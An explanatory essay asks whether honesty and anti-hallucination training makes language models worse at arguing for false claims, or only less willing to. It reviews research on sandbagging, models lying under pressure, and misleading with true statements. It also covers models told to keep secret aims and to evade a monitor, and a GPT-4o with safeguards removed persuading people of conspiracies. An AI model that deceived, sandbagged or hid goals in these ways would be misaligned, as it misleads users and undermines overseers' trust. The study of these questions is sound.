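# Does training language models to be honest and accurate make them worse at arguing for false claims?

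## The question and the two hypotheses

Developers train large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to be honest and to stop inventing facts. People also ask these models to argue for claims, some of which are false. It is an open question whether this training makes the models worse at arguing for false claims or only less willing to do so.

Suppose a user asks a model trained to be honest and accurate to write the best possible case that NASA faked the Moon landings. The model may refuse, or it may argue the other side instead, explaining how we know the landings happened. It may comply but argue weakly, or build the whole case from true facts arranged to mislead. Or it may argue as well as it would have without the training.

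A refusal doesn't show how good the essay would have been. If the model writes a weak essay, it may have lost some skill or may be holding back, and a reader who sees only the essay can't tell which. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses the term "sandbagging" for deliberately giving a poorer answer while implying that it is the best the model can do. Anthropic wants Claude to decline openly instead.

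### Honesty, accuracy and ways of misleading

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separated two properties that everyday talk runs together. An honest system states only what it believes. A truthful system states only what is true, whatever it believes. In their notation, for every statement S:

Honest: states(S) ⇒ believes(S)

Truthful: states(S) ⇒ true(S)

The second property is factual accuracy. A model that takes the Moon landings to be real and affirms them is honest and accurate. If a model had learned only from hoax literature, took the landings to be fake and told users so, it would be honest but inaccurate. If that model affirmed the landings because its training rewarded the answer, it would be accurate but dishonest.

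Researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, Jones and Bergen (2024) report that some think models have the right kind of connection to the world for beliefs, while others think models learn only patterns in the form of language. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, avoid the dispute by counting as a model's belief the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it toward a falsehood. To measure honesty, they then put the model under pressure to say something else and compare the two answers. They found that accuracy and honesty do not always improve together. Across 27 models from five families, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87)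 but to be less honest (−0.60).

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement made without any aim to mislead. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare it to a student's guess on a hard exam question. For example, a model might say that Bill Kaysing self-published his hoax book *We Never Went to the Moon* in 1974, when the right year is 1976. Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's belief and that the model intends the receiver to accept as true. A model that affirms the landings when asked neutral questions, and then assures a sincere questioner that nobody has walked on the Moon, fits that definition. To separate hallucination from lying, *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) measures how often a model answers a plain factual question wrongly, and how often it does so when it knows the answer and the prompt supplies a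 motive to mislead.

Fabrication means inventing evidence for a claim, such as a memo in which a nonexistent NASA engineer describes the film set. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, define paltering as the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression, and distinguish it from making false statements and from passively leaving out relevant information. A paltering essay could point out that the astronauts' photographs show no stars in the sky and that NASA erased its original Apollo 11 telemetry tapes. Both statements are true, so a fact-checker would find nothing to correct, but the essay would not mention that a camera set for sunlit ground cannot record faint stars, or that copies of the broadcast survive.

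Whether the essay would be a lie depends on who reads it and what they understand. Anthropic applies its honesty rules to sincere assertions and exempts performative ones, which both parties know do not directly express the speaker's own views. A persuasive essay that a user requests is exempt, although Claude may add a caveat. When Claude speaks for itself, the rules forbid even technically true statements that create a false impression. Anthropic uses its rules on harm, rather than those on honesty, to decide whether Claude should help a user deceive other people. Honesty training built on these rules would not target requested essays, so if it made them worse, that would be a side effect.

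### What post-training changes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two main stages in making a chat model. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, from which it learns language and a broad stock of information. Post-training then adapts this "base model" to its use. Developers give it more examples to imitate, such as sample dialogues, and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. Honesty training and most anti-hallucination training usually happen in post-training. Honesty training rewards a model for saying what it takes to be true, including when that means admitting ignorance or wrongdoing. Anti-hallucination training mostly rewards accurate statements or abstention and penalises invented claims. But the skill of arguing probably comes in large part from pre-training. Jones and Bergen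 note that pre-training text contains a great deal of human persuasion, whose rhetoric and argument a model can learn to mimic. The dispute is therefore about how post-training affects abilities acquired in pre-training.

One influential answer is the superficial alignment hypothesis, the view that a model learns what it knows during pre-training and that post-training mainly teaches it a format and style of response. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) makes this view measurable, using the length of the program needed to bring a model to a given level of performance on a task. For mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, pre-trained models could already reach strong performance, but often only with programs of megabytes or gigabytes. After post-training, a program of less than a kilobyte was enough. Because these results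 cover only abilities that post-training made easier to use, they don't show whether it can make another ability harder to use.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, offer a formula that helps with this. When training keeps a model close to its base version, the ideal result is a reweighting of what the base model would have written:

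q(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here p₀ is the base model's probability of giving response y to prompt x, and q is the probability after training. R is the reward, β sets how strongly training holds the model near the base, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. A penalty makes a response less likely but never brings its probability to zero, so the model could still produce a strong hoax essay. Li and Liu caution, however, that a probability above zero is too weak a standard, and that what matters is whether the model can produce the response within a limited number of attempts. A severe enough penalty could make the strong essay too rare to appear within that limit.

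The reward in the formula also depends on the prompt, so ideally, penalizing false answers to factual questions would not change how a model responds to requests for one-sided essays. But real models use the same weights for every prompt, so training on one kind of request can affect responses to another.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) gives evidence that post-training can affect an ability while the underlying information stays in the model. It compared six base models with their post-trained versions on whether German texts came from a human or an AI. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal states separated the texts well, but the models' own answers did not, and post-training made those answers worse on average at telling the two apart (d′, a standard measure of this ability, fell by 0.34). On a second task, judging whether negated statements were true, post-training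 instead improved the answers of several base models that had done poorly. Judging a text is a different skill from arguing a case, so this is only an analogy, but it counts against the assumption that post-training must leave existing abilities unchanged.

### Spillover and separability

The spillover hypothesis is that honesty or accuracy training lowers a model's argument strength for false claims. Argument strength means how far listeners' views shift toward the side the user assigned, counting only conversations where the model does argue that side. A model that has learned to hedge, concede good objections and avoid unsupported statements might carry those habits into the Moon essay. If so, readers would find the essay less convincing even when the model was willing to write it, and a cleverer request would not restore the lost strength.

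The separability hypothesis holds that training a model to be honest and accurate changes whether it will argue for a false claim but leaves its ability to do so intact. It predicts that the model will more often refuse or argue the side opposite to the one requested. Once a user finds a wording the model accepts, though, the essay should be as strong as before the training. Ren and colleagues make the same distinction more generally, between a model's propensities (its tendencies to act in certain ways) and its capabilities.

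One likely outcome falls between the two hypotheses. The model may accept the request but decline to fabricate evidence, and the essay may persuade fewer people without the invented memo. The model's arguments are then weaker under that instruction. To test whether the model has also become less able to argue, an experimenter would have to explicitly permit it to invent evidence and see whether its arguments regained their strength.

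The answer matters for preventing misuse. If the spillover hypothesis is correct, each improvement in accuracy also makes a model less useful to propagandists. If the separability hypothesis is correct, improving accuracy doesn't by itself protect against this misuse, and developers have to rely on refusals, monitoring and control over who can use or modify the model.

### Willingness and strength in one equation

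Many experiments report a single figure, the average change in listeners' belief toward the assigned side. That average mixes the two things at issue:

E = c·E₁ + (1 − c)·E₀

E is the average belief change over all conversations. The compliance rate, c, is the share of conversations in which the model argues the assigned side. E₁, the argument strength, is the average change in those conversations, and E₀ is the average change in the rest. E₀ should be near zero if the model simply refuses, and can be negative if it argues for the other side.

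The average change in belief cannot by itself distinguish the two hypotheses, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose listeners rate their belief in the Moon hoax from 0 to 100, and a model before honesty training has c = 0.8, E₁ = 12 and E₀ = −8. The average change is then 8 points. If training lowers compliance to 0.5 and changes nothing else, which fits separability, the average drops to 2 points. It also drops to 2 points if E₁ alone falls, from 12 to 4.5, as spillover predicts.

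Researchers have begun to measure whether a model tries to persuade separately from whether it succeeds. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, built a test that scores only the attempt. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, used that test to identify the conversations in their experiments with human participants in which the model tried to persuade.

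Even E₁ needs care, because it is an average over whichever conversations remain. Suppose training leads a model to refuse to argue for the Moon hoax but still defend a more plausible theory. E₁ would then cover an easier set of claims after training than before, and could rise without any gain in skill. A fair comparison holds the claims and the listeners constant.

### A weak claim or a weak arguer

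The research is hard to interpret mainly because false claims usually have weaker evidence behind them. If a model argues less well for the Moon hoax than against it, the reason may be the weaker evidence rather than a lack of skill at arguing for false claims. Costello and colleagues give this difference in evidence as a reason to expect a truth advantage, the extra persuasion a speaker gets when the assigned claim is true.

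Research on how chatbots talk people out of conspiracy theories suggests that the supply of evidence matters a good deal. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a chatbot that only supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, lowered belief by 11.6 points, about as much as one that was trying to persuade. The only version whose effect differed credibly from the standard treatment was told to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument. Someone arguing that the Moon landing was a hoax has few sound facts to start with, and has to make up the difference by misleading with true statements or inventing false ones.

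The handicap for false claims varies between settings. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had chatbots argue for right and wrong answers to quiz questions. They found only limited evidence that the chatbots were more persuasive when arguing for right answers, and this advantage appeared when participants were already very confident in their own answer. Listeners who cannot check the evidence may not notice that it is poor. An experimenter therefore cannot assume a standard handicap and subtract it.

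A single model's gap between true and false claims is therefore weak evidence of spillover, since the gap could have existed before any honesty training. Measuring how honesty training changes the gap would be more informative. An experimenter could take two copies of one base model, give them the same post-training except that only one receives honesty training, and have both argue the same true and false claims to comparable listeners. If the honesty-trained copy were weaker on both kinds of claim, it would have become a worse arguer in general. A loss only on false claims, or a clearly larger loss on them, would indicate spillover. No published study appears to have run this experiment with human listeners, so the existing evidence is indirect and comes from several kinds of research.

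## What honesty and anti-hallucination training rewards, and what that predicts

Each method's training examples give some grounds for predicting how it will affect one-sided essays. If the examples include requests to argue a side, the scores developers give those essays directly change how the model writes them. If they don't, any change has to come through generalisation, meaning that the model carries over what it learns on other prompts.

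### Rewarding abstention over guessing

The simplest anti-hallucination method changes the scoring of short factual answers. Under ordinary grading a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess can only help, which is why the student in Kalai and colleagues' comparison never leaves a blank. Developers can change this by subtracting k points for a wrong answer. If the model has a chance p of being right, a guess earns on average

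p − k(1 − p)

Abstaining earns 0, so guessing raises the expected score only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). With no penalty, any guess that might be right raises it. A penalty of 1 point makes guessing worthwhile only above 50% confidence, and a penalty of 3 points raises that threshold to 75%.

Suppose a user asks when Bill Kaysing published his Moon-hoax book, and the model gives 1976 a 40% chance of being right. Without a penalty for wrong answers, answering "1976" scores 0.4 points on average. With a 1-point penalty, it scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so training favours "I don't know".

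This method needs questions with answers that a grader can look up. A request for the best case that NASA faked the landings has no such answer, so the training gives the model no direct reason to refuse it or to write it badly. The habit could still carry over. If the model applied the threshold to the essay's thesis, which is almost certainly false, it would decline to write. If it applied the threshold to each sentence, it would drop the invented NASA memo but keep the true remark that the photographs show no stars, and the result would be a paltering essay.

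### Rewarding claims that pass a fact-check

Longer answers need a different kind of score, such as the share of claims that a reference source supports. In preference training on fact-checked claims, a developer samples two answers to a prompt such as "Write a short biography of Buzz Aldrin", splits each into separate claims and checks them against the source. If the source supports 9 of the 10 claims in one answer and 6 of the 10 in the other, the developer trains the model to make the first answer more likely relative to the second. But an answer with only four safe claims, all of them supported, would score higher than either, so a model can also improve its score by saying less.

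Reinforcement learning can apply similar checks to each sentence. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, designed such a method after finding that models with extensive training in reasoning hallucinated more than their counterparts on three benchmarks. A second language model compares each sentence of the reasoning with evidence from a source such as Wikipedia. A sentence scores 1 if the evidence implies it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 if the evidence does neither. The total reward for a response with N sentences is

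R = R_answer + (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N)/N

where R_answer is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and each r is the score of one sentence. A correct answer reached through two supported sentences, one neutral sentence and one contradicted sentence earns 1 + 1/4 = 1.25. With four supported sentences it would earn 2. The method also assigns credit within a response. A contradicted sentence becomes less likely even when the response as a whole scored above average, and a supported sentence becomes more likely even when the response scored below average.

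Li and Ng's factuality reward is designed for questions with a correct answer and supporting evidence, not for requests for persuasion. If a developer applied its sentence-level scoring to the Moon essay anyway, "NASA faked the landings" would score −1. The sentences about the missing stars and the erased telemetry tapes would each score 1, because the check doesn't cover what the writer left out. The invented memo might score 0 rather than −1, since an encyclopedia would contain nothing about an engineer who never existed. Such a reward would therefore favour paltering over fabrication, but it would do little to discourage inventions too obscure for the evidence to contradict.

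Some anti-hallucination training does not reward accuracy or abstention. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, studied errors that appear when developers fine-tune a model on facts it does not know. As the model learned the new facts, its accuracy on questions it had previously answered reliably fell about 15 percentage points from its peak. Adding a penalty for drifting from the output probabilities of an earlier snapshot of the model reduced the drop to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. The penalty also did not reduce the quality of the model's responses when applied during training on general instructions. This method gives little reason to expect spillover, because it keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour and does not teach it to hedge or refuse.

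### Training honest answers after dishonest prompts

To make a model more honest, developers often write or generate honest answers and train the model to reproduce them. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used several datasets of this kind in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. Many of the examples begin with a system prompt (standing instructions from an app's operator) that tells the model to deceive the user. In one example, the model has to play a car-repair expert who dismisses grinding brakes and warning lights as normal. The user asks whether the assistant has any deceptive goals, and the model is trained to answer by disclosing its instructions.

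In other examples, the assistant has already misled the user, who then asks whether its last response was honest. The researchers trained the model only on the honest answer to that question. The misleading response serves as context, so the training neither rewards nor penalises it.

These datasets are closer than a fact-check to a request to argue for a falsehood. The system prompt tells the model to convince a driver that grinding brakes are harmless, but the driver wants real advice and doesn't know about the instruction. From such examples, the model could learn not to deceive the person it is talking to, which would not affect how it handles an open request for the Moon essay. Or it could learn a broader lesson, not to promote false claims on instruction, which would make it less likely to comply with that request. The honesty datasets do little to rule out the broader lesson because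 they don't pair open requests for one-sided essays with strong essays.

Under either lesson, the training should mainly change whether a model agrees to argue for the false side. In the examples, the model discloses its instructions or answers honestly, and it never accepts the false side and then argues for it weakly. The effect could be large in persuasion experiments, because researchers often assign a side in the system prompt without telling the participant. For a model with this training, that setup closely resembles the brake-repair example.

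### Training a model to report on itself

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to admit its own errors. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each one twice, once with a correct answer from the assistant and once with a wrong one. In all 770 examples, the user then asks whether that answer was true, and the assistant correctly says yes or no. They trained the model on both assistant turns, so the training included giving false answers as well as admitting to them.

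No example asks the model to argue a side. If the lesson carried over to the Moon essay, the model would write the essay as before but admit, when asked, that the essay was misleading. The predicted loss of persuasiveness depends on the format. Someone who reads a finished essay never sees the admission, but in a live conversation the listener can ask "Is that really true?", and an honest reply would undo much of the persuasion. If the developer collects the admission in a separate channel that the listener cannot see, persuasiveness should not change.

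### Written rules for requested arguments

These methods rarely cover open requests to argue a side, but developers' written rules do, and some training methods use such rules to generate examples or judge responses. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's exemption for performative assertions covers brainstorming, listing counterarguments and role-play as well as persuasive essays. Claude may also tell falsehoods to a user who has asked it to lie to them. The exemption applies only when the listener understands that Claude isn't giving its own views. A business building on Claude may give it a different name and personality, but may not have it supply false information that could deceive users. Claude could therefore write the Moon essay for a user who requested it, but a website could not use Claude to persuade unsuspecting visitors that the landings were fake.

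In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, its published rules for its models, OpenAI (2025) tells them to give balanced answers by default but generally to fulfil requests for an argument from any point on a spectrum of opinion. If a user asks for the case that cities should limit buildings to three storeys, the model should write that case instead of explaining why the policy is a bad idea. It should also take part in role-play and creative work without imposing an objective point of view. The wording concerns opinions and doesn't specify whether a factual falsehood such as the Moon hoax counts as one. OpenAI has revised the document twice since then. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August 2026 revision clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which could affect the Moon essay. The notes mention no change to the rule on one-sided arguments.

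This kind of exemption is meant to let a model be honest and still argue for false claims, but the examples are less clear-cut. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader. The approved answer complies, but it opens by noting that his regime was responsible for millions of deaths. If training teaches a model to add such statements, or the caveats that Anthropic permits, its essays could become less persuasive to readers who see them, even if the model can argue as well as before.

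A written rule also doesn't show what the training achieved. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes the document as partly a target and says that its models do not yet follow it perfectly. One difficulty is that principles can conflict, as when a request for the Moon essay sets helpfulness with writing against concern about misinformation. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Anthropic researchers, reports that when a specification gives no clear guidance on such conflicts, the training signals often become mixed and models resolve the conflict in different ways. The study gave models 300,000 scenarios that forced a choice between values, and in more than 220,000 of them at least one pair of models disagreed significantly. The study measured which values the responses favoured, so the results are evidence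 of whether a model will write the essay and much less of how good the essay will be.

### How the training could weaken an argument

Refusing or switching sides lowers compliance, as separability predicts, but a partial switch is harder to classify. Suppose the model writes four paragraphs arguing that the Moon landing was a hoax, then adds a fifth that debunks them. If a researcher counts the essay as compliant, the fifth paragraph lowers argument strength, which looks like spillover, but if the researcher counts it as a failure to argue the assigned side, it lowers compliance instead.

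When an essay does argue only for its own side, the lack of fabricated evidence should weaken it more for some claims than for others. Moon-hoax writers can use plenty of odd but true details, so they don't need an invented memo. A rumour that somebody made up last week may have no misleading facts to support it, which leaves a model that won't invent evidence with little to say.

Hedging could weaken even the true parts of the essay. Abstention training rewards admitting uncertainty, and Anthropic wants Claude to convey no more confidence than it has. If those habits carried over, the model might write that the missing stars "raise questions" where a committed hoax writer would call them proof. This could happen if, for instance, neurons tied to admitting ignorance were also active during persuasive writing. A well-calibrated model would hedge little when arguing that the landings were real,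 because it is nearly certain that they were. Hedging would therefore weaken arguments for false claims more than arguments for true ones, as the spillover hypothesis predicts.

The broadest possible effect is a general change in the model's character. A model trained on many examples of candour might become scrupulous in every setting, conceding good objections and presenting the other side fairly. It would then argue less forcefully under almost any prompt, even one that openly asked for propaganda to use in a novel. A model that had only learned to stop inventing dates would change in fewer settings.

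### How better knowledge could strengthen an argument

Accuracy training could also make a model better at arguing for falsehoods. Jones and Bergen list breadth of knowledge as one reason language models might be persuasive. A model can bring up little-known facts and answer objections because it has seen many versions of the same dispute. They also note that the selective use of facts blurs the line between rational persuasion and manipulation. A model that remembers the Apollo records accurately has more true details that it can select and arrange to mislead.

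Accuracy also helps an essay persuade readers who check its facts. If the Moon essay gives the wrong year for Kaysing's book, a sceptical reader has a reason to distrust the rest. Anti-hallucination training might therefore make a false argument more persuasive to readers who look things up and less persuasive to readers who would have believed the invented memo. We can't tell which effect is larger just from what the training rewards.

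### How far honesty training generalises

Most of these predictions depend on how well the training generalizes beyond its examples. Casademunt and colleagues tested this on open-weight models from Chinese developers, which have learned to censor topics such as the Tiananmen protests. They fine-tuned two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on honesty examples unrelated to those topics, then asked 90 sensitive questions ten times each. For the smaller model, the share of relevant facts that appeared across the ten answers rose from 26% to 73%. The training examples did not contain these facts, so the model must have known them already, and the training led it to disclose more of them.

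The same experiments give reason to treat a higher honesty score as weak evidence of a change in character. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on Alpaca, a standard set of instructions and answers that wasn't designed to teach honesty. This raised honesty scores too, though less than the data made for that purpose. When the researchers kept the Alpaca questions but had another Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write the answers, the benefit disappeared. They suggest that ordinary chat data may itself encourage honesty, that fine-tuning may weaken the effects of earlier censorship training, or that the original Alpaca answers may pass on values that are not specifically Chinese.

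Honesty training also transfers in other settings, though not completely. A summary of *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, by Anthropic researchers, reports that general honesty fine-tuning raised honesty from 27% to 65% in tests where models had been making statements they believed to be false.

Li and colleagues' self-report training transferred further. After learning to admit mistakes on school questions, GPT-4.1 was tested on tasks in which the system prompt gave it an aim and told it to keep that aim secret. When asked directly, the original model always denied having a secret aim. The trained model admitted it almost every time and made few false admissions. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.98 out of 1. The researchers then varied the training, using hard questions that the model reliably got wrong. Training on admissions that matched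 the model's own belief transferred well, but training on admissions that matched the true answer mostly did not. This suggests that honesty generalises in a way that factual accuracy may not, and that honesty training is more likely than anti-hallucination training to shift a model's character.

Other evidence suggests that training does not easily shift a model's character. The LessWrong post *Models don’t seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes training mid-sized models on their own plausible but false reasoning. This usually affected later behaviour in nearly the same way as training on true reasoning, and even training on statements that contradicted what the models knew led to only a little unrelated dishonesty. The experiment pushed models toward falsehood, so it is only indirect evidence about training them toward candour. Its results may differ from the self-report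 results because Li and colleagues trained models to admit something when asked, then tested the same behaviour in new situations. Writing a weaker essay is a different behaviour, so the training may have little effect on it.

Li and colleagues also checked whether their training had damaged the skills the model needed for its secret aims. Two of their four tasks required it to influence a user while acting as a tutor, either by getting the user's email address or by making the user receive a suspicious link. Training did not significantly change the model's success rate at its secret aims or its ability to avoid detection by a monitoring model. This supports separability for a skill related to persuasion. But with only 20 runs per condition on each task, the tests could have missed a moderate decline, and getting an email address differs from arguing for a false claim.

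Two side effects show how such training could weaken an essay without removing any skill. The trained model often gave short answers, like those in its training examples, which hurt its performance on difficult benchmarks until the researchers prompted it to reason step by step. It also followed system instructions less often when they conflicted with a user's request, 61% of the time, down from 72%. The researchers traced this change to the practice in giving false answers, not to the admissions. An experimenter who assigned the Moon-hoax side through a system prompt could easily mistake this loss of obedience for an effect of honesty.

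## Experiments that tell a model to stay truthful while arguing for a falsehood

A researcher can instruct a model to follow, for one conversation, the kind of rule that honesty training is meant to make permanent. For example, the model could argue for a conspiracy theory once with no restriction on its methods and once using only accurate statements. If listeners are persuaded less under the rule, the difference estimates how much the rule weakens the case. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) reported three experiments that allow this comparison in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. In a later revision, they added a comparison of four released models and retitled the paper *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*.

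### Three experiments on conspiracy theories

The experiments included 2,724 Americans. Each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, so that their belief had room to rise or fall.

Each participant then talked with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, which was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. Participants could send up to ten messages before rating the theory again. Those who heard the case for the theory learned only afterwards that the model had misled them, so its claims were not performative assertions. This is closer to deceiving a user than to writing a Moon essay on request.

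One experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed by further training, and another used the standard version. Both models were instructed in the system prompt to make the most persuasive case possible and were explicitly allowed to lie and invent evidence. In the last experiment, the standard model was instructed to persuade "without lying or inventing evidence" and to aim for accuracy as well as persuasion.

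To see whether the model followed the instruction, the researchers used one language model to split the replies into separate factual claims. Another, connected to a search engine, scored each claim from 0 (completely false) to 100 (completely true). It checked 95,705 claims, about 40 per conversation.

The table's figures for the rise in belief come from the revised paper, and the other columns come from the first version, where the rises were 13.7, 11.9 and 4.83.

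| Model and instruction | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it | Accuracy of claims for the theory | Accuracy of claims against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, free to lie | 13.6 | 12.1 | 70 | 79 |
| Standard model, free to lie | 11.9 | 12.9 | 77 | 89 |
| Standard model, accurate arguments only | 4.55 | 11.2 | 90 | 91 |

When GPT-4o was free to lie, it raised belief in conspiracy theories about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against them. With or without its safeguards, the model was not significantly more persuasive on average when arguing against the theories than when arguing for them. In one conversation with the safeguards removed, a participant began 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The model cited supposedly classified documents and laboratory findings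 of metals in the air, and the participant finished at 99%.

With the safeguards removed, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 8% of those who heard the case for it, a difference that does not show in the averages. Small shifts were more common among those who heard the case for their theory. Participants still rated the arguments for the theories as stronger, at 4.11 out of 5 against 3.84, and said they learned more new information from them.

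The experiments measured these effects right after a one-sided conversation. When a second chatbot then corrected the false claims, belief fell by 17.7 points, to about 6 points below its level before the first conversation. The experiments therefore show how well a model can argue for a falsehood unopposed, which is easier than winning a debate.

### What the accuracy instruction changed

The instruction made the model more accurate. The average score of its claims for the theories rose from 77 to 90, almost as high as the average for its claims against them. With the safeguards removed, 19.7% of the claims for the theories had scored below 40, about twice the share among claims against them. With the accuracy instruction, claims scoring that low were much rarer on both sides.

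The model also became much less persuasive when arguing for the theories. The average rise in belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.55, a drop of about 62%. With the same instruction, it argued against them about as persuasively as before. So the instruction weakened only GPT-4o's arguments for the false side, which is the pattern the spillover hypothesis predicts for honesty training.

But part of that drop came from conversations in which the model did not argue the assigned side. Costello and colleagues measured compliance by applying the automated judge from Kowal and colleagues' test to the model's opening reply. When assigned to argue for a theory, the model with its safeguards removed attempted persuasion in 97% of conversations, and the standard model did so about as often. Under the accuracy instruction, the rate fell to 85.2%.

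The researchers read 60 of the non-compliant conversations, those without a persuasion attempt. Often the model began by advocating the theory but ended up arguing against it as it set out accurate facts. Belief in the theory fell by an average of 14.4 points in the non-compliant conversations, more than the 11.2-point fall when the model was told to argue against the theory. The 14.4-point estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8 to 21 points, but belief clearly fell.

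### Separating compliance from argument strength

The equation for average belief change can separate the two causes. Under the accuracy instruction, the average change E was 4.55, the compliance rate c was 0.852, and the change in non-compliant conversations E₀ was −14.4. Solving for argument strength gives

E₁ = (E − (1 − c)·E₀) / c = (4.55 + 0.148 × 14.4) / 0.852 ≈ 7.8

So when the model did argue for the theory, it raised belief by about 7.8 points, roughly 66% of the 11.9-point increase from the standard model when it was free to lie. The revised paper's own figure, from a fuller analysis of the compliant conversations, is 64%.

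To see how much each cause contributed, suppose that compliance had fallen but the arguments had stayed as strong as before. The average change would have been

0.852 × 11.9 − 0.148 × 14.4 ≈ 8.0

By this calculation, lower compliance accounts for 3.9 points of the 7.35-point drop, and weaker arguments account for the other 3.5. If the causes are taken in the opposite order, weaker arguments account for 4.1 points and lower compliance for 3.3, so each cause accounts for roughly half of the drop either way.

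This is approximate arithmetic on published averages, and it assumes that the standard model always complied when it was free to lie. If it complied 97% of the time, and its other conversations lowered belief just as much, weaker arguments would account for about 60% of the drop. If the model had refused in the non-compliant conversations instead of changing sides, and so left belief unchanged, the average rise would have been about 6.7 points rather than 4.55.

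Costello and colleagues also attribute the drop to both causes. The first version of their paper describes a 67% "reduction" in effectiveness among compliant conversations, but its other numbers make sense only if 67% is the share that remained. A separate comparison in the same version supports this reading. The researchers had the model write an opening reply for the opposite side of each conversation, then kept only the topics on which it would have argued either side. On those topics, arguing for the theory moved belief 3.2 points less than arguing against it. Arguing against the theories moved belief by about 11 points, so arguing for them moved it by about 8.

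The matched comparison also guards against the risk that the compliant conversations cover easier theories. The true side kept its advantage even on matched topics, but the confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 6.1 points, so the advantage could be very small.

The automated judge introduces an error, probably in the opposite direction. It classified each conversation by the model's first reply, so a conversation in which GPT-4o argued for the theory at first but began debunking it two messages later would still count as compliant. Any resulting fall in belief would be mistaken for the effect of weaker arguments. The true loss of argument strength may therefore be smaller than a third, with more of the drop coming from GPT-4o changing sides.

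### Misleading with true statements

The model's arguments for the theories persuaded people even under the accuracy instruction, which Costello and colleagues attribute to paltering, or misleading people with true statements. To test whether the arguments depended on inaccurate claims, the researchers sorted the conversations in each experiment by average accuracy. In the most accurate quarter, arguing for a theory raised belief in it by 13.4 points with the safeguards removed, 9.7 with the standard model and 8.2 under the accuracy instruction. With the safeguards removed, the most accurate conversations were about as persuasive as the average conversation.

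That is good evidence that a persuasive case for a conspiracy theory doesn't need many false claims. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if a model had to avoid them, because accuracy wasn't randomized within each experiment. Accuracy varied by topic, and a theory with many odd but true details would be easier to argue for both accurately and convincingly. Participants also chose their own theories, and some conspiracy theories are true or partly true. An accurate case for one of those might not mislead anyone.

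In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) looked more closely at how models slant true information. They wrote 160 scenarios in which somebody faces a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product. Each came with three facts in favour and three against, which the models were to treat as true. Twelve model configurations summarised each set of facts twice, once neutrally and once on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as getting more people to buy the product. They were never told to mislead.

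The researchers scored both summaries on several kinds of slant and subtracted the neutral score from the other:

D = ψ(summary with a goal) − ψ(neutral summary)

For fact selection, ψ is the share of favourable facts included minus the share of unfavourable facts included. Leaving out one unfavourable fact raises ψ by 1/3. For framing, a judge model scores each mention of a fact as 1 if the wording favours the goal, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if it works against the goal, and ψ is the average score.

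The models rarely left facts out. The largest average change in selection was 0.031, equivalent to one missing unfavourable fact in about every eleven scenarios. But their framing shifted toward the goal in all twelve configurations, by 0.15 to 0.30. A shift of 0.2 would result if one mention in five went from neutral to favourable wording, such as describing a maximum cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900". The models also tended to put favourable facts earlier.

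So a model can slant a summary without saying anything false and while omitting almost nothing. Even a check for missing facts would do little to discourage this. But the researchers scored the texts and did not measure readers' beliefs, so the slant may have had little effect on readers. The models were also writing short decision summaries, and a model told to argue for a false conclusion might omit far more.

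In quiz experiments by Jones and colleagues, chatbots argued for right and wrong answers. They made true but misleading statements less often than false ones, but the misleading statements were associated with persuading people. This is a correlation, and the chatbots may have found it easier to mislead with true statements on questions where the wrong answer was already tempting.

### Do falsehoods persuade better than selected facts?

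If accurate but slanted arguments work as well as invented ones, a model that has learned not to invent evidence might lose very little persuasiveness. Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025), in *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*, compared the two kinds of argument. They had language models write articles that gave either a positive or a negative picture of their subject. Some articles used selected facts from mainstream news reports, while others used exaggerations or fabrications. They assigned articles to readers at random, which avoids the main weakness of sorting finished conversations by accuracy.

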